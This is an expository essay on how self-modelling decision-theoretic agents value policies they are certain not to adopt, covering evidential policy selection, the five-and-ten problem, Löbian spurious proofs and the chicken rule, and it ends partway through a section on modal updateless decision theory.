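# How an agent values the policies it is certain not to adopt

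## What a policy selector computes, and where the zero comes from

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when it is unsure of their outcomes. The standard method uses a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number (the higher the better), and a probability distribution, which records how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. The agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Most applications treat the agent as outside the world it acts on, so it needs no beliefs about its own choice. An agent that models itself as part of the world does have such beliefs. It may even be certain which option it will take, and then it has to value options that it gives zero probability of taking. A bad value matters because it can be the reason the agent never takes the option.

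### Scoring an act as a piece of news

Evidential decision theory, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's work in the 1960s, scores an act by its conditional expected utility, the probability-weighted average of utility over the cases in which the agent performs the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. If she spends a dull week studying, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she spends the week having fun, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. Studying scores 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying scores 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

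The rule scores an act by how good the news would be if the agent learned that it had performed the act. An act can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it, as in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million pounds in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take a second box containing a thousand pounds. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, taking one box has a conditional expected utility of 950,000 and taking both has 51,000. Under causal decision theory, the main rival, the agent should take both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already inside.

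In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), the evidential rule weights each hidden state of the world s by P(s | a), its probability given the act a, while the causal rule weights it by P(s). Only the evidential weights involve dividing by the probability of the act. A causal agent still needs a model of what would follow from an act it never performs, but it does not have to derive that model from its beliefs about its own behaviour.

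### From acts to policies

A policy is a complete rule that says which action to take after each possible observation. An agent sometimes does better by choosing a policy before it observes anything. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that face agents inside their own environment, illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Once she has seen a low card, showing it looks best, because p falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever the card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice therefore prefers never to show her card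 when she chooses before the draw, but if she reconsiders after drawing a low card, she shows it.

This kind of choice is called "updateless". The agent ranks policies by the beliefs it held before any observation, then does what the best policy prescribes for what it observes. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with ordinary evidential and causal choice, which both rank single actions by the agent's beliefs when it acts.

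McAllister (2011) formalizes the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The algorithm computes an expected utility for every mapping from inputs to outputs, stores the best mapping, and applies it to whatever input arrives. It computes these utilities using a function M, a "mathematical intuition", which returns the probability of each possible course of events supposing the algorithm implements a given mapping. The formalism takes M as given, and Wei Dai, who devised the theory, left open how M works.

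An evidential policy selector fills that gap with conditional probability. It picks the policy π with the highest

V(π) = E[U | π],

where U is utility and π after the bar stands for the event that the agent adopts π. Written out, with the sum running over all possible utilities u, this is a ratio:

V(π) = [ Σ u × P(U = u and π) ] ÷ P(π).

The agent's probability of adopting the policy stands below the line.

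### Two bills and four policies

Suppose a lamp shows red or green with equal chance, and the agent then takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The lamp has no effect on the bills, and utility equals dollars. There are two signals and two actions, so there are four policies. Suppose also that the agent is certain it will take the $5 bill whatever the lamp shows.

| Policy | Average payout if adopted | Agent's P(π) | V(π) as a ratio |
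|---|---|---|---|
| Always five | 5 | 1 | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 |
| Five on red, ten on green | 7.50 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |
| Ten on red, five on green | 7.50 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |
| Always ten | 10 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0 |

The numerator is 0 because the denominator is 0. The event "U = 10 and the agent adopts always ten" cannot be more probable than the event "the agent adopts always ten", which has probability 0. The same is true for every other value of U, so every term of the sum is a utility times 0. If the agent had given "always ten" a probability of 0.01, with a $10 payout in all those cases, the ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10, which is correct.

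Without the lamp, this is the five-and-ten problem, a standard test case for agents that reason about themselves (its best-known version concerns agents that search for proofs). With the lamp, the definition of the event π matters. Everitt and colleagues define it as the set of all histories that agree with the policy, so the events for different policies can overlap. If the lamp shows red and the agent takes the five, the history agrees with both "always five" and "five on red, ten on green". Under this definition, the second policy would have probability one half in the example and a value of 5 instead of 7.50, because conditioning on it makes the agent certain that the lamp is red.

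*Conditioning on Conditionals* encounters a similar oddity. If there are two observations and two actions, with all four combinations equally likely, and the agent rules out one action after the first observation, three combinations remain. The probability of the first observation then drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although choosing a response should not change what the agent is likely to see. A policy selector can avoid the overlap by treating the whole policy as the output of its decision procedure. It then adopts exactly one policy, so the probabilities of the four policies add up to 1. The policy "always ten" has probability 0 on either reading.

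### Undefined, arbitrary or unreasonable

An agent that computes 0 ÷ 0 may have no value to work with. The ratio formula for conditional probability gives no answer when the condition has probability zero, as Hájek (2003) stresses in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. Jeffrey's formula for the utility of a proposition has the same restriction. Some writers count this as a merit. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends a requirement of "austerity", under which a theory should not force an agent to rank things that the agent is sure cannot happen. Leaving these values undefined is reasonable in an account of what an agent prefers. In a procedure for choosing, however, it leaves "always five" as the only candidate with a score, so the agent takes the five without comparing it with any alternative.

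Everitt and colleagues instead rule out the zero by requiring their agent's model to give every action a positive probability after every history that can occur. They acknowledge a mismatch, since the policy in their formalism is deterministic but the model must give positive probability even to actions the policy would not take.

A designer might instead require a value for every policy. Under Hájek's proposal, which takes conditional probability as basic and derives unconditional probability from it, "always ten" can have a value even though the policy has probability 0. But the rest of the agent's beliefs don't determine that value. Multiplying both sides of the ratio formula by P(π) leaves v × 0 = 0 as the only constraint on a value v, and 10, 0 and minus one million all satisfy it.

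An agent observes one choice and one payout, so it cannot observe how the payout depends on the choice. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this is why the obvious answer, that the right number is 10 because the bill is worth 10, helps less than it seems to. Someone who gives that answer is describing the problem from outside, and has already split the world into an agent and a payout that depends on what the agent does.

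Adding a little doubt gets rid of the zero and can still leave a bad value. Let the agent's hardware have a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, for instance because a cosmic ray flips a bit. Let such a fault be the only way in which the agent would ever adopt "always ten", and let it also do damage that costs 100. Now the ratio exists:

V(always ten) = [0.000001 × (10 − 100)] ÷ 0.000001 = −90.

"Always five" is still worth 5, and the agent keeps the five. The probability of the fault cancels, so the answer is still −90 even when that probability is one in a billion.

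The −90 is correct as the average result over the cases in which this agent adopts "always ten". But the fault causes the loss, not the ten-dollar bill, and an agent that chose "always ten" by ordinary deliberation would not suffer it. The value is spurious because it reflects the agent's belief that it will not take the option rather than what taking it would bring. Demski and Garrabrant's own example is an agent that almost always takes the left path and expects to go right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, with other bad consequences to follow. If that expectation is why it goes left, something has gone wrong. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that such an agent, supposing that it takes the best action, would pay a significant sum to have someone reset it.

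Suppose the agent might adopt "always ten" because of a damaging fault, with probability f, or for some innocent reason, with probability q. Then V(always ten) = 10 − 100 × f ÷ (f + q), which exceeds 5 only if q is more than 19 times f. If f is one in a million, q must be above 19 in a million. The value depends on the relative probabilities of the causes the agent can imagine for the choice, not on the total probability that it makes the choice.

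This also explains why *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* can say that, in the plain problem, the agent's estimates become perfect as soon as it gives taking the ten any probability. The payout there depends only on which bill the agent takes, so every way of taking the ten pays 10.

### Why experience does not correct the value

A wrong value can persist because the agent never gets evidence against it. Suppose the agent faces the lamp and the bills every day, and starts out with a value below 5 for "always ten". It compares the two values and takes the five. It receives $5, as it predicted, and it was also right that it would take the five. Now consider two hypotheses about the other bill. On one, the agent would come away with 10 if it took that bill, and on the other, with −90. Both predict $5 for an agent that takes the five. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict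 equally well doesn't change their relative odds, so the agent learns nothing about the ten even if it takes the five for a thousand days.

Overestimates do not last. If the agent assigned "always ten" a value of 40, it would adopt that policy, see that its certainty had been mistaken, and collect $10, which would show that 40 was too high. An underestimate can persist because it keeps the agent from trying the policy and discovering the error. This loop is self-confirming. The agent's certainty that it will not take the ten allows the ten to have a low value, and because of that low value the agent does not take it. An agent that is certain of taking the ten, and takes it, is just as consistent, so checking that an agent's beliefs match its behaviour does not distinguish the good case from the bad one.

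A closely related loop occurs in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies a learner that always picks the option with the highest current estimate. In the paper's simplest example, each option gives a random reward of 0 or 1, and the learner starts with one trial of each. If the best option gives 0 on its trial and another gives 1, the learner never returns to the best one.

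For problems with finitely many possible reward functions, they prove that such a learner can get stuck for good exactly when there is a "decoy", a false reward function that is correct about the option it ranks highest but wrong about a better one. An example is the belief that the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth −90. The learner's losses grow only logarithmically over time unless there is a decoy, in which case it has some positive probability, possibly very small, of picking the inferior option in every later round.

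Background knowledge can rule decoys out. If the learner knew that the two options' average rewards add up to 15, it could infer from a long run of fives that the other option averages 10. The bandit learner resembles a policy selector only in that its error persists. The learner's low estimate comes from an unlucky draw, whereas a policy selector can get one from self-knowledge alone.

### Where the certainty comes from

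Standard idealisations imply that the agent is certain of its policy. The output of a deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact, and probability theory in its usual form assumes logical omniscience, meaning that every logical truth gets probability 1. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should know its own action. By the same argument, a policy selector assigns probability 1 to the policy it adopts and probability 0 to every other policy.

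An agent can be uncertain about the world, and so about which action it will take, while being certain of its policy. Suppose an agent is sure it has adopted "five on red, ten on green" but thinks the two colours are equally likely. It gives each bill an even chance of being taken, but still assigns probability 0 to the policy "always ten".

Demski and Garrabrant grant that real machines are not logically omniscient, but they think an agent with limited reasoning power may run into the same trouble. An agent that knows its code but does not fully trust its hardware is in the cosmic ray case again. A policy can also get probability 0 when the agent is not certain about any single action. Everitt and colleagues restrict their policies to a finite lifetime because a policy that covers infinitely many steps typically has probability 0. For example, an agent that treats each future action as a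 fair coin toss assigns probability 0 to any particular infinite sequence of actions.

An agent built without beliefs about its own choices would lose much of what makes evidential choice attractive. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) deliberately design agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Other agents may be predicting this one or running similar algorithms, and an agent that models itself can take its own choice as evidence about theirs. Two copies of such an agent can then reason their way to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

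Soares and Fallenstein raise the difficulty twice, first for actions and then for policies. For actions, they note that in a deterministic environment, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to "the agent takes action a" whenever the agent will not take it. Conditional probabilities given that action are then undefined, so evidential reasoning cannot identify the best action. Deliberately making the agent unsure of what it will do is a partial remedy, but they find it unsatisfactory. They are more concerned that the conditional distribution, even where it exists, may contain "spurious correlations" about what could cause the agent to act that way, which have no bearing on what the action would achieve.

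Soares and Fallenstein return to the question when they discuss updateless decision theory. If A() is the output of the agent's algorithm, a version of the theory that maximises expected utility would evaluate each policy π conditional on A() = π. This event again has probability zero for every policy except the actual one. For those other policies it is also a logical contradiction, because a deterministic algorithm would have to output something other than what it outputs. Other programs in the environment may depend on A(), such as an exact copy of the agent or an opponent that mirrors it 80% of the time. The agent would need to know how the contradiction affects each of these programs, and which laws of logic would fail. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that these questions are meaningful.

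## Can a deliberating agent be certain of its own choice?

The zero in the ratio formula comes from certainty, so one response is to deny that an agent can be certain of a choice it is still making. Philosophers have mostly debated this for single acts, but their arguments carry over to policies if adopting a policy counts as one large act.

### The perfectly rational chooser

In a short blog post, *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) states the problem for a perfectly rational agent that follows Jeffrey's theory. The agent decides between A and B by comparing E(U | A) with E(U | B). If E(U | A) is higher, the agent has no chance of doing B, so P(B) = 0 and E(U | B) is undefined. But the agent was supposed to reject B because E(U | B) was lower.

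Pruss's first answer is that people are not perfectly rational. They always have some chance of "screwing up", so P(B) stays above 0 even when B is much worse than A. Pruss is not entirely satisfied with this, because someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture might say, "I may be imperfect, but I have no chance of choosing the torture." The torture would then have no defined value, and it would be unclear what makes choosing the donut rational. Pruss leaves open whether this is a good objection.

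Pruss's other reason concerns Good's theorem, which people usually take to show that information helps rational agents. Under some independence conditions, a perfectly rational choice made with more information has at least as high an expected value as one made with less. This is false of imperfect agents, who may use the extra information badly. Reading the theorem as a fact about rationality therefore requires making sense of an agent that is certain to maximise expected utility, but such an agent lacks expected values for the options it is certain not to choose. Pruss thinks the theorem could probably be extended to the limit of increasingly perfect agents, but would prefer not to need that.

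Fallibility also helps a designer less than it seems to. It ensures that E(U | B) is defined, and if mistakes occur independently of everything else, E(U | B) equals the expected utility of choosing B deliberately. If mistakes come with other trouble, as with the hardware fault, E(U | B) is too low. This underestimate does harm if B is the better option, though not if B is torture.

Jeffrey's own treatment, in the chapter *Decision*, relies on the fact that deliberation takes time. The probabilities of the options change while the agent deliberates, and the option it chooses ends up with a probability near 1. Jeffrey writes "near" because an agent can bungle an attempt or revise a decision. The probabilities of outcomes given each option stay fixed, a condition that Jeffrey calls rigidity. If an agent is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its probability of taking the ten climbs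 from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.999, the value of taking the five stays at 5 throughout.

Jeffrey discusses the case of certainty in two notes. The first is about a gene variant that gives its carriers a 0.2 probability of cancer. Jeffrey keeps P(cancer | variant) at 0.2 even when P(variant) = 0, and says that the equation linking this conditional probability to the unconditional ones does not define it. The second is about Newcomb's problem. At the moment of decision, ratios no longer determine the options' values, but "continuity considerations suggest" that the good option stays good and the bad one stays bad. In effect, the agent keeps the values it gave the options just before it became certain.

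This works for an agent that starts out undecided and has sound conditional beliefs. An agent that is certain from the beginning has no earlier value to keep. Rigidity also preserves bad values, so an agent that starts out valuing the ten at −90 still values it at −90 when it takes the five.

### The argument from betting

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two theses. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent gives none of its options probability 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, which some philosophers favor, it gives them no probabilities at all.

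Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, defends the strong thesis. An agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is, so Spohn sees no use for the probability. When someone says "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter", Spohn takes the remark to be about circumstances. The speaker thinks it unlikely that the weather will be warm enough, or that someone will offer 1,000 marks for wearing them.

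Spohn's other argument is that bets cannot measure an agent's probabilities for its own acts. A common way to measure a probability is to find the price at which an agent would either buy or sell a bet. If 45 is a fair price for a bet that pays 100 if it rains, the agent's probability of rain is 0.45. But an agent can win a bet on its own act by doing the act. In Rabinowicz's illustration, act A is worth 4 less than act B. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A brings a net gain of 5, which makes A the better act, so the agent buys the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but its net gain is only 2, so the agent declines it. The ratio therefore does not determine which bets the agent accepts, and there is no betting rate to identify with a probability.

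*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) gives a different argument for the strong thesis, which applies to the two bills as follows.

1. The agent can take the ten or the five. Someone also offers it a bet, at price c, that pays 1 if it takes the ten.
2. It now has four options. Taking the ten with the bet is worth 11 − c, and without the bet 10. Taking the five with the bet is worth 5 − c, and without the bet 5.
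3. At any price below 1, the best option is to take the ten and the bet. The agent will therefore pay anything up to the full prize.
4. The fair price of a bet that pays 1 is then 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent gives the ten probability 1 and the five probability 0.
5. For Levi, an agent can only choose among acts that it regards as serious possibilities. The five is no longer one of them.
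6. The best act is the only option left, so a rule of rational choice has nothing to exclude.

Levi rejects this conclusion and therefore the assumption that the agent's probabilities for its options set its betting rates. An agent could coherently have probabilities for its options that don't set its betting rates, but Levi calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Steps 1 to 4 produce the same zero as Pruss's puzzle.

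The weak thesis on its own might not remove that zero. Levi's version requires only that every option be a serious possibility, and a serious possibility can have probability 0. For example, if an agent has infinitely many equally probable options, each has probability 0 even though the agent has excluded none of them, so the ratio formula fails for all of them.

### Replies to the argument

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument needs an agent that is certain it will do A once it has bet on A. This amounts to certainty about its own rationality, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz also points out, against Levi, that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerve. Similarly, an agent might pay nearly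 1 for the bet together with the ten, but much less for the bet by itself. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls the whole combination, so such doubt cannot arise. An agent that considers the bet by itself is predicting its act instead of choosing it.

Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no ordinary betting rates for its current options, because being offered a bet changes its motives. But this may only show that betting rates sometimes fail to measure belief. Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would measure it better. The agent promises to buy or sell a bet on A at a stated price, and the other party decides which. Suppose the bet pays 100 and the agent's probability for A is 0.3. At a price of 40, the agent expects to lose 10 if it has to buy, and at a price of 20, it expects to lose 10 if it has to sell. A cautious agent with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell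 accepts only at 30. The promise gives it no extra reason to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare.

Rabinowicz also thinks these probabilities can be useful, for instance by letting an agent save effort on options it is unlikely to choose. This saving matters for an agent with very many policies, but it also makes the agent less likely to reconsider a policy it has undervalued.

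James Joyce replied, also in 2002, that probabilities for one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent. Liu and Price (2019) quote his reply at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks it is enough to keep the probability of an act out of the calculation of any act's expected utility. He can do this as a causal decision theorist, but an evidential agent that relies on the ratio definition of conditional probability loses this safeguard when P(A) is zero.

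Joyce holds that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so an agent that is sure it will decide against A can become confident, without new evidence, that it will decide on A. Its confidence follows how desirable A looks compared with the alternatives. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, uses a similar idea to define when an agent takes itself to control something, which is when its probabilities track what it finds desirable. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about terminology, because what Joyce counts as a kind of belief, the philosopher Frank Ramsey would have called an intention. On any of these accounts, though, an agent moves towards the $10 bill only if the bill already looks better. If the bill's value is undefined or −90, the agent's freedom to change its beliefs does not help.

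Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the strong thesis because it would leave gaps in an agent's probabilities every time it deliberates. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, set out several of his objections. An agent's probability for an act would vanish when it started to deliberate and return when it finished, and neither change would follow the usual rule for learning from evidence. Onlookers could also have a probability for the act while the agent, which often has better evidence, could not. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. If Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden with a new clue, it would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and there is no new figure yet. This reply fits a program that has not finished its calculation, but not an ideal agent that knows the result from the start.

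### Values without probabilities

If the strong thesis is right, the agent no longer gives "always ten" probability 0. But the ratio formula then gives no value for any policy, including the one the agent will adopt, because every denominator is missing.

Rabinowicz suggests that an evidential agent could have probabilities for outcomes given its acts without having probabilities for the acts. Hájek argued in 2003 that some conditional probabilities exist where the unconditional ones do not. Rabinowicz tests such a partial set of beliefs by asking whether one could in principle fill in the missing probabilities so that the ratio formula holds. This test is easy to pass. If each of the four policies for the lamp and the bills is given a probability of one quarter, the beliefs are consistent whether "always ten" is certain to bring 10 or certain to bring −90.

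Spohn favours a model by Peter Fishburn that starts with a separate probability distribution over consequences for each act. Applied to policies, this lets a designer enter 10 for "always ten", whatever the agent believes about its own behaviour. But the designer needs a source for the distributions, and Spohn compares deriving a whole family of them from an agent's preferences to pulling an elephant out of a hat. A policy selector needs one distribution per policy, and even an agent with two actions and ten possible observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

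### When others predict the policy

The strong thesis also affects events that depend on the agent's choice. Let H be an act and E an event that is more likely if the agent does H. Spohn shows that a probability for E fixes a probability for H:

P(H) = [P(E) − P(E | not H)] ÷ [P(E | H) − P(E | not H)].

An agent without a probability for H therefore cannot have one for E either. An agent that chooses one act at a time loses only some of its probabilities, because Levi allows it to predict its later choices. An agent that selects a policy settles all its later choices at once, so it loses the probability of anything that depends on any of them, including other agents' predictions of its policy.

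Rabinowicz describes a game that illustrates this. Player X moves first and can go up or down. If X goes down, the game ends and both players get 9. If X goes up, Y moves. If Y goes down, both get 0. If Y goes up, X moves again, and both get 10 if X goes up and 0 if X goes down. If X chooses move by move, it has to predict its own last move before it can make its first. If X selects a policy, it can choose "up, then up" as a single option, and it needs to know how Y responds to each policy.

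Suppose Y has studied X's program and plans to go up with probability 0.95 if X's policy includes going up at the last move, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. "Up, then up" is then worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is more than 9. X can work this out without any belief about which policy it will adopt, if it is given the two probabilities.

X must then have no opinion about how likely Y is to plan to go up. If X thinks the chance is 0.5, perhaps because Y did so in half of its past games against copies of X, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.05) ÷ 0.9 = 0.5 as the probability that X's policy is to go up at the last move. Jeffrey finds the same problem in Newcomb's problem, where the usual description fixes the agent's probability for its own act. If the predictor is right 95% of the time given either choice, and also 95% of the time given either prediction, the agent must consider itself equally likely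 to take one box or two. Jeffrey and Levi both conclude that such cases are not proper decision problems.

That conclusion is hard to accept when the agent is a program that other programs can read. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, argues that an agent's decision-making is as open to outside influence as its digestion, and counts it as a strength of the evidential theory that it allows for this. An agent that learns about predictors from a single model of its world that includes itself will usually assign some probability to what they do. If X can run Y's analysis of X's program and finds that Y's chance of planning to go up is 0.95, the formula gives (0.95 − 0.05) ÷ 0.9 = 1. X is then certain that its policy goes up at the last move, and every policy that goes down there has probability 0.

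## Agents that search for proofs, and the chicken rule

An agent can also compare its options without probabilities, by proving what each would bring. It has its own source code and a program that describes the world, and it looks for proofs of statements such as "if this program outputs 'take the ten', the payout is 10". Decision theorists took up such agents as an exact model of updateless choice, because one such statement covers every place where the agent's program runs, including copies and predictions. The difficulty with options the agent is certain not to take also arises here in logical form, because the agent can have a valid proof that such an option has the bad value.

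### How a valid proof leads to the five

Demski and Garrabrant write the five-and-ten problem as two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

```
U():                                  # the world
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():                                  # the agent
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
       "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
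       where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if there is a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent receives the value of the bill it takes, and it takes the five only if it finds a proof that doing so pays more. If the search runs long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

One reason is that in formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes the five, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true, and it stays true with any other number in place of 0. This is the logical counterpart of v × 0 = 0, which holds for every v.

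The other reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. With □X for "X is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can already prove. A consistent system therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P, which is what endorsing all its own proofs would require.

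The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, and so is "L is provable", because the system can check any proof that exists. So P is provable. The system can carry out this argument, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". If it also proves "if P is provable, then P" (□P → P), it can conclude "if L is provable, then P". This is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and therefore P is too.

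For the agent above, let P be the sentence "(if A() = 5 then U() = 5) and (if A() = 10 then U() = 0)".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it returns 5.
3. The world returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is also true.
5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true.
6. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove □P → P.
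7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

(Because the search is finite, a full proof needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.) Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent takes the five because it has proved that the ten would bring 0, and it can prove this only because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Further reasoning cannot help the proof-searching agent, because it has made no mistake, whereas an agent that wrongly values the ten at −90 has a false belief and only lacks evidence against it.

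### Why the length of proofs is a poor guide

The program takes the ten by default and needs a proof to take the five. An agent that treated the two bills alike would accept the first proof it found that gave a value to both, whatever the values, and take the better bill. Its choice would depend on the order in which it searched. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten in this simple world, because a short proof about U() shows that taking the five gives 5 and taking the ten gives 10.

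This success depends on how simple the world is. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev considers a world that runs a long calculation before paying out the 10. A normal proof that the ten pays 10 has to work through the whole calculation, but a spurious proof in favour of the five can leave it out, because it shows that the agent never triggers it. Making the world more complicated therefore lengthens the normal proof and leaves the spurious one about as long as before. If the calculation ended in a payout of 0 instead of 10, the agent might correctly take the five because of a spurious proof.

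Slepnev's main example is an agent that gets its proofs from a separate routine. The agent checks each proof and takes an action if a valid proof shows that the action is best. Slepnev writes a routine that looks only for a proof that the action worth 5 is best. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent receives a valid proof and passes up the action worth 10. The designer therefore has to control which valid proofs the agent encounters first, as well as having it check that they are valid.

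### The chicken rule

The chicken rule adds a step before the search for values. If the agent can prove that it will not take an option, it takes that option at once. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a program of this form, where S is a formal system such as Peano arithmetic:

```
A():
    for each option a:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a        # the chicken rule
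    for each option a:
        find a value u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u"
        (if there is none, stop with an error)
    return the option with the highest u
```

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches through all possible proofs in S for a proof of a given statement will stop only if S proves the statement, so an agent with the oracle can find out immediately what S proves. No real computer could contain such a device, but assuming one makes it possible to ignore limits on search time.

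The argument that the rule never takes effect assumes that S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Suppose S proved "A() ≠ a" for one or more options. The program would return the first such option on its list, say b, so S would have proved a false statement, "A() ≠ b". This contradicts soundness, so S cannot prove "A() ≠ a" for any option a.

It follows that S proves at most one value for each option. If it proved both "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", it could also prove that A() ≠ 10, because U() cannot have two values. In the five-and-ten problem, S can prove from the code of U() that taking the ten gives 10 and taking the five gives 5. The agent can therefore find only these values, and it takes the ten.

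The rule blocks the bad derivation at step 2. A proof of P, together with the normal proof that the ten pays 10, would give a proof that A() ≠ 10. If the ten is first on the agent's list, the rule would then make the agent take it, and P would be false. The system can no longer prove that if P is provable, then P is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. The world's program calls A() twice, once to decide whether to put a million in the closed box and once to determine what the agent takes. S proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box. The rule gives a value to the untaken option while keeping the prediction dependent on the agent's choice. The same argument works for a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs.

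### The origin of the rule and a version without an oracle

The rule came from attempts to make Wei Dai's updateless decision theory precise. In an earlier version, the agent searched for proofs up to a maximum length. Slepnev disliked this because the maximum was a "magic constant" that could not come from the world's program alone, and a search with no maximum could stop at a spurious proof. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the danger of such proofs. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Vladimir Nesov recalled that he had formulated the rule that April as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev proposed an agent with an oracle in late 2011, Nesov noticed that the rule gave a cleaner result in that setting.

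Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) relates the rule to the standard proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it halts. Given a supposed universal predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The agent treats its own proof system the same way.

Nesov also describes a version that needs no oracle. The agent first runs its proof system for a fixed number of steps and acts contrary to any statement it proves about its own action. Suppose the normal proofs of the options' values have length L or less. If a spurious value for an option also had a proof of length L or less, combining the two proofs would show, in little more than 2L, that the agent does not take that option, so it is enough for the initial run to cover proofs of this length. The agent can then search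 from the shortest proofs upwards and will find the right values first.

The designer has to know L, so this version brings back a constant like the one Slepnev disliked. A commenter also pointed out that the number of steps is part of the agent's program, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed that this could happen, in which case the method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the number is raised.

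### Trying the best outcomes first

An agent can also get the effect of the rule from the order in which it considers outcomes. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each one, and takes the first such action it finds. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical agent, it first looks for a way to get a payoff of 3 by exploiting the other player and finds none. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

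Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that this agent does not take some action a. It would then also prove that taking a leads to the best outcome on the list, since a false statement implies anything. The agent would therefore take either a or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. If the proof is correct, the agent cannot take a, so it takes the other action and gets the best outcome anyway. Any spurious proof about a therefore does no harm.

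This protection covers only the agent's own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the same procedure to find the best action for a program that always outputs "low". The actions "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program provably does not output "medium", so there is a proof that "medium" would be worth 3. If the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it wrongly reports "medium" as the best action.

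Modal updateless decision theory restates such agents in provability logic, a formal logic of the symbol □. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains the translation with an example similar to the two bills. Let T mean "the agent takes the ten" and W mean "the payout is 10". The agent takes the ten exactly if it can prove that doing so pays 10, and the payout is 10 exactly if the agent takes the ten:

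T ↔ □(T → W), and W ↔ T.

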